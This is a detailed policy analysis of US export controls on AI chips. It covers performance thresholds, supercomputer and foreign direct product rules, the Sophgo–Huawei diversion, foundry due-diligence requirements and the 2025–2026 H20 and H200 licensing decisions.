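The L4 is a small data-centre card that companies use to run finished models and process video. About eight L4s would match one H100's computing power on paper, but they communicate through ordinary server slots and would work together much less well. The L4 was far below both limits in the 2022 rule. Its die is only about 295 square millimetres, so its density is above 5.92 and it falls under the stricter paragraph of the 2023 definition. The density limit probably catches more in this case than the risk of training large models would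 justify.

The RTX 4090 had never needed a licence for China under 3A090, because its interconnect is slow. With a TPP of 5,285, it came under the new definition and required a notice. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which uses the same die with about 11 per cent fewer working processor cores. Its TPP is about 4,707, 2 per cent below the 4,800 limit, so as a gaming card it needed neither a licence nor a notice. If Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centres, its density of 7.7 would have put it in 3A090.a.

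Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It performs about 296 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die is 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 that would have met the first test in paragraph b, and its density is 9 per cent below the 3.2 that would have met the second. This puts the H20 close to the practical ceiling for a single die.

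Nvidia made the H20 comply with the 2023 rule by using an expensive die at a small part of its capacity. The chip has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, which made it poor value for training, as BIS intended. But the new definition did not limit interconnect or memory bandwidth, and Nvidia made both high. The H20 exchanges data with other chips as fast as the H100 does, and its memory made it good at running trained models, which led to later restrictions.

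The L4 and the H20 also show that the two measures do not rank chips by usefulness. The H20 has the higher TPP and much faster connections, yet only the L4 needed a licence. A buyer building a large AI system in China would almost certainly have preferred the H20.

### Complaints about complexity

Exporters had trouble with the 2022 rule from the start. At a public briefing six days after its release, the Commerce Department official responsible for export administration said more than 100 written questions had already arrived (Kendler, 2022). BIS later received 43 relevant public comments, which it sorted into 78 topics and answered in the October 2023 rule.

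One commenter argued that only a small group of specialists in both semiconductors and export law could fully understand the controls, and that smaller companies might break them unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of parts, programs and pieces of technical information, each of which a company might have to analyse or label. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but agreed to simplify it.

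BIS made changes in response to several complaints. It worked with an advisory committee of industry experts on the definition of TPP. It considered publishing a guide to the calculation, as it had for adjusted peak performance in 2006, but decided that a simpler formula would be better. It also dropped the instruction that a chip listed under another entry could need a licence if it matched the performance in 3A090. Companies had objected that their compliance systems could not handle goods that in effect belonged to two entries. BIS instead added a paragraph z for these items to nine other entries, including those for encryption equipment.

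It also required exporters to put the new codes on their paperwork. An invoice for a controlled chip had to show whether the chip belonged to 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so that a foreign buyer would know it could not freely resell the chip. For the nine other entries, the exporter had to begin the goods description in the customs filing with the letter z. These labels help officials and honest resellers track a chip, but a smuggler can leave them off.

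Some companies objected to needing a licence for a whole computer just because it contained one controlled chip. BIS kept the requirement, replying that buyers could otherwise get the chips by ordering them inside computers. It did accept that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, so the category excludes DNA sequencing machines, network security devices and internet routers, even if they contain a fast chip. Exporters must therefore determine a machine's purpose before they measure its chips' performance.

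Commenters also asked for more time. One said BIS staff were unprepared to explain the rule soon after its release. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The agency gave exporters 30 days' notice of most of the 2023 changes.

The commenters' complaint about complexity was largely fair. TPP and density are simple to calculate, but they are a small part of the rules. An exporter also had to determine whether a chip was for data centres, which entry it belonged to, where the customer had its headquarters and whether an exception applied. BIS itself got the interconnect limit wrong when explaining the definition. Even so, exporters filed fewer licence applications in the first year than the 1,700 that BIS had predicted for the 2022 rule as a whole.

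### Supercomputers and what exporters can know

The 2022 rule also required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and the volume is about that of a room 65 feet long and 64 feet wide with a 10-foot ceiling.

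About 5,100 A100s would reach the limit, based on their rated 64-bit speed. About 4,500 H20s would also reach it, based on their reported speed of 44 trillion 32-bit calculations a second. An exporter might sell a few H20s without a licence under the 2023 definition of 3A090, but need one if it knew that the buyer was putting thousands of them in one room. Because this control applies to the finished machine, it addresses the weakness shared by all limits on single chips.

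The supercomputer definition is also stricter than the 2006 rule on adjusted peak performance, under which BIS did not count clusters joined by Ethernet. When a commenter asked what sort of connection makes a group of processors a supercomputer, BIS gave Ethernet as one example. The processors must be in one place, however, so computers that work together over the internet across long distances do not count.

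The control covered almost every stage of a supercomputer's life, from design and installation to repair. No licence exception applied, and BIS generally presumed that it would deny applications. Exporters needed a licence to send a replacement part for a supercomputer to China, even if an exception would normally cover that part. One commenter warned that the control might cover an ordinary laptop used in connection with a supercomputer. BIS did not answer the question about the laptop, and replied only that the definition of a supercomputer had clear technical limits.

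Even when the limits are clear, an exporter may not know what a Chinese customer has built. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that the operator of a computer installation below the limit on the day of a sale might later "quietly" upgrade it with parts from other suppliers. A signed statement from the customer would describe the machine only at the time of signing, so to be safe, exporters might have to get a new one from every computer installation in China, whatever its size, for every sale. The commenter asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers instead.

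BIS answered that it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List, its public list of organisations that require special licences. Exporters had to assess the information that reached them in the normal course of business and look further if something seemed wrong, but BIS did not expect them to question every computer user in China. It also added warning signs to its guidance for exporters, including a customer's stated plan to build a supercomputer and a customer being known to make products for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers.

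The Entity List works best for organisations that officials already know about. In 2015, for example, BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors and other parts in its TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers. BIS believed these machines were used in nuclear weapons work. By 2022, seven of China's national supercomputing centres were on the list. A private company that gradually adds chips to a data centre is much less likely to be listed.

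BIS made the control workable for exporters by limiting their duty to what they know or have reason to suspect. It did not find a way to detect the upgrade that the commenter described. An exporter who asks sensible questions and receives false answers may have complied with the rule even if the chips end up in a supercomputer. BIS predicted that the supercomputer control would produce five more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer entries.

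Exporters faced a similar difficulty with the headquarters test, which BIS extended worldwide in 2023 to stop Chinese firms from training models at their own data centres abroad. In the same document, BIS asked the public how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information needed to identify one.

BIS was also unsure whether it had defined supercomputers correctly. As chips improve, more commercial data centres will pass 100 petaflops. In 2023 it asked for criteria that would keep the control on machines supporting foreign governments but exempt purely commercial ones. Size and speed don't distinguish the two, so an exporter would have to find out whose work a data centre runs.

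## Chips made abroad and the foreign direct product rule, 2020 to 2026

The thresholds in 3A090 would achieve little if they covered only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, Samsung makes some in South Korea, and Korean companies supply most of the fast memory packaged with these chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a finished chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a server assembler and then to a buyer in China without entering the United States.

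The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made abroad. An older rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, but it rarely applies to these chips. The main American contributions are the software used to design a chip and the machines used to make it, and neither becomes part of the chip.

The foreign direct product rule has several versions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), each applies to a particular combination of goods, destinations, users and uses. An item is subject to the EAR if it meets two tests, even if no American company ever handles it. The product test is whether the manufacturer used specified American technology, software or equipment. The destination or party test depends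 on where the item is going or who is involved in the deal.

### From Huawei to AI chips

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make chips for Huawei in Taiwan, so in May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei. It covered chips that Huawei designed and a foreign factory made with specified American technology or equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others until August 2020, when BIS extended the rule to any deal to which Huawei was a party and to items that would go into Huawei's products. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei the following month.

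The Huawei version depends on the customer, so it covers a simple phone chip as well as a fast AI chip. In October 2022 BIS added a version that depends on the chip, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR. It covers chips and computers that meet the definitions in 3A090 and 4A090. At first it applied only if they were going to China, separately or inside other equipment. BIS added more countries in 2023 and the rest of the world in January 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

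As a result, nearly every 3A090 chip made with American tools is now subject to the EAR, wherever it goes. But a sale needs a licence only if the destination, the customer or the use requires one.

BIS also expanded its controls on named organisations in October 2022. It marked 28 organisations on the Entity List with a "footnote 4", which means foreign manufacturers need a licence to supply them with items made using specified American technology, even items far below the 3A090 thresholds. A year later it added the same footnote to 13 Chinese organisations that develop advanced chips, including Biren and Moore Threads. In December 2024 it added a footnote 5 to restrict supplies of chipmaking equipment to companies that support China's production of advanced chips.

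A company on the Entity List might try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension will last until 10 January 2027.

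### A chip designed in Beijing and made in Taiwan

Suppose an unlisted company in Beijing designs a data-centre chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip performs 500 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its die measures 600 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it with a 7-nanometre process. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Specification.** The TPP is 500 × 8, or 4,000, and the performance density is 4,000 ÷ 600, or about 6.7. The TPP is below 4,800, but the chip still falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92.
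2. **Product test.** TSMC's factory uses American machines to deposit and etch the layers of a chip. A single essential machine is enough to meet this test if it is the product of specified American technology.
3. **Destination test.** The chips are going to Beijing, so they meet this test too.
4. **Licence.** TSMC needs an American licence to send the chips from Taiwan to China, and BIS presumes that it will deny the application.

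The requirement would still apply if the chips went to the company's own data centre in another country, because the company has its headquarters in China. Slowing the chip to 180 trillion operations a second would avoid the requirement under these thresholds, because its TPP would then be 1,440 and neither 3A090 nor section 734.9(h) would cover it. But if BIS had given the company a footnote 4 designation, TSMC would need a licence even for the slower chip.

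TSMC knows which machines it uses and how large the die is, but it relies largely on what the customer says about the chip's speed, its final destination and the ownership of the company.

### What a foreign manufacturer has to know

When BIS invited comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent listed what a manufacturer outside the United States newly had to find out: whether a footnote 4 organisation was involved, whether its product was or contained a 3A090 chip that would end up in China, and whether the product would go into a Chinese supercomputer or be used to develop or make parts for one.

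The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the burden had grown, but replied that each version of the rule amounts to a series of questions, and that a company can stop as soon as one answer rules that version out. This works well for questions about the product. For example, a company that makes only simple sensors can quickly establish that none meets the definition in 3A090.

It is harder to tell who counts as a party to a transaction. One commenter asked about a footnote 4 company that only owns shares in the firm that assembles a product. Another asked about a footnote 4 company that profits from a deal between firms not on the Entity List but plays no other part in it. BIS answered that both cases would depend on the facts. Buyers, consignees and end users count as parties, but BIS lists them only as examples. A manufacturer that is unsure can ask for an advisory opinion.

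BIS says that if a company buys a footnote 4 organisation's product and adds a foreign-made part to it, the part needs a licence if it meets the product test. This applies even if the finished product never goes back to the listed organisation and the organisation earns nothing from the work, because BIS regards the work as a continuation of that organisation's production. The supplier of the part must therefore know what else its customer is putting into the product.

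BIS offers a model certificate that a supplier can sign to tell a buyer that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later sale met the destination or party test. The supplier usually knows how it made the item, and the buyer is more likely to know where the item will go next. BIS first wrote the certificate for the 2022 rules and extended it in 2023 to all the foreign direct product rules. The certificate is voluntary, and a dishonest company could sign it falsely.

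Even large companies can get the product test wrong. In 2023 the American hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS found that Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacture rather than the whole process. Seagate sold to Huawei openly, so the case was much easier to detect than one involving a hidden buyer.

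### Objections to the rule's reach

Under these rules, a Taiwanese company may need permission from Washington to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. When a commenter questioned whether the 2022 changes were legal, BIS replied only that they were consistent with the Export Control Reform Act. That reply covers American law but not the complaint that the United States is imposing its policy on companies in other countries.

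Foreign chipmakers comply because they need American machines, spare parts and design software, but this dependence also gives them a reason to look for alternatives. One commenter warned that manufacturers would design American content out of their products, and asked BIS never to apply the China-focused rules to the least sensitive goods. BIS refused because it considered some of these goods important to its national security aims. Another commenter proposed temporary licences for civilian sales when foreign competitors could supply equivalent goods and allied governments had not adopted similar controls. BIS promised to keep reviewing the rules and to watch for signs that companies were avoiding American content.

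The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for nearly all of the American industry's revenue, wrote in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) that about 70 per cent of that revenue comes from customers abroad. It asked the Commerce Department to assess how far foreign competitors were replacing American technology and whether past controls had achieved their aims.

In reply, BIS makes a good case that foundries producing the most advanced chips cannot easily switch suppliers, because those chips require American technology, software and tools. The commenters' warning is more convincing for ordinary chips, whose manufacturers have more choice of suppliers.

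### Sophgo and Huawei

The foreign direct product rule works only if the manufacturer knows what it is making and for whom. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 but continued to make chips for other Chinese designers, including Sophgo. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

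Estimates published in 2025 of how many dies Huawei obtained ranged from about two million, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to nearly three million, by the researcher Lennart Heim. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, Congressman John Moolenaar called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei had obtained "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies". A 2026 letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee refers to "potentially millions" of chips. These numbers are uncertain, but a few stray shipments could not account for even the lowest estimate.

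Huawei was still using the dies long after TSMC stopped the shipments. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited TechInsights' finding that key parts of the newer Ascend 910C came from TSMC and the Korean memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay an estimated $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the sales involved. The committee's December letter praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable".

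In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, in a group of 14 entries for China and two for Singapore. It also tightened the rules for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, by issuing what the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule. Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper describes the rule as a response to the Sophgo revelations.

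### Why a foundry cannot read performance from an order

When a foundry accepts an order, it receives a file that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip but does not list the chip's TPP. To calculate the TPP, an engineer would have to identify the circuits that multiply numbers, count them, and determine what bit lengths they use and how fast they will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) accepted that it can be difficult to assess performance from a design file, and added that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all.

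The customer can supply the missing figures, but one that wants to evade the controls has a reason to lie. BIS tried to address this in 2023 by adding a warning sign to its guidance. Whatever the customer claimed, the foundry was supposed to look further if a product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with AI chips. By 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds.

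Packaging is another problem. A foundry prints many dies on a slice of silicon called a wafer, then often sends the wafer to a separate company that cuts it up, encloses the dies and connects them. A customer could order dies that look harmless and then have the packaging company combine several in one product, which the foundry would not see.

BIS therefore chose measures that manufacturers could check for themselves. Foundries know which process they use and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. The rule covers logic chips, which process data, if they are made at the 16/14-nanometre node (a manufacturing generation) or a more advanced one, or if they have non-planar transistors. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that every such chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. If they cannot overcome this presumption, they must follow the licence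 requirements for a 3A090.a chip.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. It does not apply to finished computers, and it does not change how anyone else classifies a chip.

### Three ways to overcome the presumption

The first option in the January 2025 rule let a foundry rely on the chip's designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and a foundry could accept their figures for TPP and performance density. A second group, "authorised" designers, had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. These designers had to give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reported it to BIS every quarter, along with the products and quantities it had sold them. Since 13 April 2026, authorised status has lasted only 180 days after a designer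 applies to join the approved list.

Foundries must also complete a questionnaire about each authorised designer. Some questions cover common signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. If the answer to any of these is yes, the foundry must investigate.

The other two options depended on the chip's transistor count. If the foundry packaged the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it could certify that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies could package the chip and certify the transistor count. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

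Nobody has to count the transistors. BIS uses an approximation:

Approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

If a package contains several dies, the company adds up their transistor counts. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so the 600-square-millimetre chip from Beijing has an approximated count of about 55 billion, far above the limit. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP of 1,440, but slowing the chip to that level would not change its transistor count, so the presumption would apply to both versions.

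The limit can also miss chips that 3A090 covers. A 300-square-millimetre chip made with the same process would have an approximated transistor count of about 27 billion, which is below the limit. If it had the A100's performance density of 6.04, its TPP would be about 1,810, high enough for 3A090.a to cover it. Selling the chip to China would still require a licence, but the foundry would get no warning from the transistor count. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. Such a chip is possible, though a buyer would need many of them to match a few large ones.

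Transistor counts are a poor guide to AI performance in other ways too. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip has 92 billion transistors and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, but the H100 is much faster at training neural networks. Apple avoids the problem because it is an approved designer, but a small company with a large, harmless chip would have more difficulty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since companies were unlikely to use them for AI training. It also asked for an exemption for shared wafers, on which several customers each print a few hundred prototypes to save money. The association warned that the procedure for packaging companies could not work as written. A foundry needed the packaging company's certificate before it could ship the wafer, but the packaging company could not examine the finished chip until it had received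 and packaged the wafer. Before shipment, the packaging company could only certify the plan.

The association also asked BIS not to count dummy transistors, which do no calculations but help the factory produce an even surface. But under BIS's formula, two dies of the same size made with the same process have the same count, regardless of how many of their transistors work.

BIS expected the foundry rule to produce about 375 more licence applications a year. It assumed that most foundry business would continue without a licence, because most of the revenue came from designers in Taiwan and partner countries.

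### Doubts about whether the rule applied

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule was separate, but it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the Diffusion Rule. Foundries could therefore wonder whether they still needed a licence to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had decided not to enforce the foundry rule itself, but the Moolenaar letter it quotes complains only of "ambiguity".

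Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect, according to the committee's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). The letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites a June 2026 Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped plans for tighter guidance to chipmakers. A front company like the one Moolenaar described could have placed new orders while foundries were unsure what to check. BIS made its position clearer in November 2026 by revising the presumption and keeping it in force.

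### The November 2026 revision

In its November 2026 rule, which also covers remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the options for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that foundries and packaging companies can no longer rely on transistor counts if the designer, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

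| Way to overcome the presumption | Designers in the listed countries, or with a parent there | Other designers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Available if the designer qualifies | Available if the designer qualifies |
| Foundry packages the chip and certifies the number of transistors | Closed | Available |
| Approved packaging company certifies the number of transistors | Closed | Available |

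The change targets a scheme in which a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into smaller dies with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. Under the revised rule, the foundry must treat the subsidiary's chips as 3A090.a, even if the dies are small, unless the subsidiary qualifies through its status as a designer.

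Designers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join the approved list or be authorised. The revision in effect closes all three options to them. This could affect much more than AI. If a Chinese company designs a phone or car chip for a 16-nanometre process, a foundry in Taiwan would have to treat the chip as a data-centre AI chip, even if it had only a few billion transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association had wanted BIS to exempt these small chips.

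A legitimate designer in Singapore can still apply for approval. But small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor options, and Korean manufacturers could lose some business because of the change. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

Foundries now have to establish where a designer is and who ultimately owns it before they know whether the transistor count matters. BIS requires them to look for direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. If a designer registered in Ireland had a Chinese parent hidden behind other companies, the foundry could correctly confirm that the die was below the limit and still let the designer use transistor options that its ownership made unavailable.

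## Memory bandwidth, the H20 and the H200, 2024 to 2026

Nvidia's H20 fell just under the 2023 limits in 3A090, so Chinese internet companies could order it openly and without a licence. They bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed mattered more for some of the work its buyers wanted to do.

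### Running a model on an H20

For each token (a short word or part of a word) that a chatbot writes, the chip has to read all the model's weights once and perform about two operations per weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number, so that together they fill 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 reads 3,350. With a single user, the reading sets the pace:

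H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

The H20 is 19 per cent faster than the H100, although its TPP is only 15 per cent as high. One token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 could perform enough operations for about 2,100 tokens a second, so its lower arithmetic speed does not slow it down here.

This changes when many users share each pass through the weights. The table shows the maximum total tokens per second each chip could produce across all its users.

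| Users at once | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 30 | 1,714 | 1,436 |
| 44 | 2,114 | 2,106 |
| 200 | 2,114 | 9,571 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. A company with heavy traffic would therefore prefer the H100, but its advantage is smaller than the bottom row suggests, because the chip must also store and read a record of each conversation, and users cannot share these records. After loading the weights, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for the records and the H100 has 10. If the conversations are long, the H100 may run out of memory well before it has 200 users.

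TPP was a fair guide to how poorly the H20 would train a large model, but a misleading guide to how well it would generate text. This matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train such models by having them generate attempts at many problems and rewarding the good ones, so fast memory speeds up part of the training too.

### The memory controls of December 2024

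The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with memory as a separate product, adding high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used with AI chips, to the control list in December 2024. It argued that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The agency was worried about uses such as cyberattacks and helping people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. Exporters had to comply from 31 December.

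The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

A stack of HBM3, the type in the H20, transfers 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Early HBM2 stacks, a design from 2016, reach about 2.8. A typical memory chip from a gaming card transfers 64 gigabytes a second over 168 square millimetres, or about 0.4. The limit separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin, and because it applies to density, a manufacturer could not get below it by selling smaller stacks. BIS also created a licence exception, with conditions, for HBM with a density below 3.3.

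The control targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which relied on Korean memory for its Ascend processors. China could still get HBM inside a finished chip, because 3A090.c excludes memory already packaged with a processor. In early 2025 Nvidia could send China an H20 containing 96 gigabytes of HBM without a licence, even though a Korean company needed one to send a single stack of the same memory.

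### The H20 letter of April 2025

The government closed this gap with a letter, because the EAR allow BIS to tell a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular product without changing the published rules. Nvidia told investors that the government informed it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Five days later, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

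The H20 control was the first American control on finished AI chips to depend on memory bandwidth. It also brought back interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped from 3A090 in 2023. The government published no limits for either. Outsiders could infer from the H20's specifications that a chip would be controlled if it had 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth or 900 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, but they could not tell how officials would treat a chip with slightly less of both.

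Nvidia had built up stock and placed orders for a chip with few buyers outside China. It warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion but recorded only $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales it had expected to make before the quarter ended. AMD, whose MI308 came under a similar requirement, estimated its charge at up to $800 million. Both companies had designed their chips to comply with the published thresholds, but the letters showed that compliance did not guarantee they could keep selling them.

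### The reversal of August 2025

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the chip was well behind Nvidia's best and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

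Critics doubted that the arrangement was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The payment also weakened the original argument for the licence requirement, because giving the government a share of the revenue does not keep a chip out of a supercomputer.

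The H20 still needed a licence in August, as it had in April, but Nvidia was now more likely to get one. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip, and China went on to discourage its companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### A threshold for granting licences

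In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, a share he called a tariff. BIS put the decision into its rules the following month.

The control thresholds in 3A090 determine whether a chip needs a licence. In January 2026 BIS left them unchanged and added a licensing threshold, which determines how officials will treat the application. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. If a chip is at or above either limit, BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence.

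| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. It still needs a licence under 3A090, but its TPP and memory bandwidth are each about a quarter below the licensing limits. The MI325X is only 0.4 per cent below the TPP limit and 8 per cent below the bandwidth limit. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is far above both.

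BIS seems to have designed the 2026 limits to fit two existing chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which it named as examples in the rule. Any TPP limit between 20,919 and 36,000 would have sorted these four chips in the same way, and BIS picked one just above the MI325X. This reversed what happened after October 2023, when Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the limits. BIS gave no analysis of what a Chinese military user could do with a chip at 20,900 that it could not do with one at 15,000.

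The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carefully defined memory bandwidth to cover all traffic between the processor and its DRAM, inside or outside the package. Exporters may instead count traffic to memory reached through the processor's connections to other chips as interconnect bandwidth, but they must count it as one or the other. Since the rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, a designer could in principle lower a chip's DRAM figure by attaching some of its memory that way. BIS made this hard to exploit by restricting the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

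The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. For shipments from other countries, BIS kept the presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. That allows the government to collect its 25 per cent as an import duty, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Trump imposed the 25 per cent tariff the day before the rule took effect, on a narrow group of AI chips including the H200 and MI325X.

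BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. Exporters had become unsure whether sales to those companies needed a licence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to a different part of the EAR. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that it did.

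### The conditions for an H200 licence

An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies a series of facts, several of which concern supply in the United States. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users.

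An exporter can check the first certification against its order book. The second is a claim about what a factory in Taiwan would have made without the Chinese order, and Nvidia makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related TSMC processes. High-bandwidth memory is also in short supply, according to ABC News, but the certification about factories does not mention memory, so a shortage would affect the certifications only if it delayed an American order.

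BIS also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of shipments for use in the United States, according to the rule's introduction. The regulation itself applies the 50 per cent to total TPP, which gives the same result for a single model because all its chips have the same TPP. The exporter counts shipments for US use from the chip's launch to the application date. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States by then, it could export up to 300,000 to China and Macau.

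The cap rules out chips designed only for China, because a chip with no US sales has an allowance of zero. But it does not set a ceiling on China's total computing power, because the H100, H200 and MI325X each have their own allowance. The cap also depends on where American customers use their chips. A cloud company may take delivery in Texas and later move the servers abroad, and the exporter would have to know about the move to count correctly.

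The remaining certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no barred organisation will have remote access to them. It must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and obtain the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers.

If the buyer will rent out the chips over a network, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers. It covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and a cloud company's customers change.

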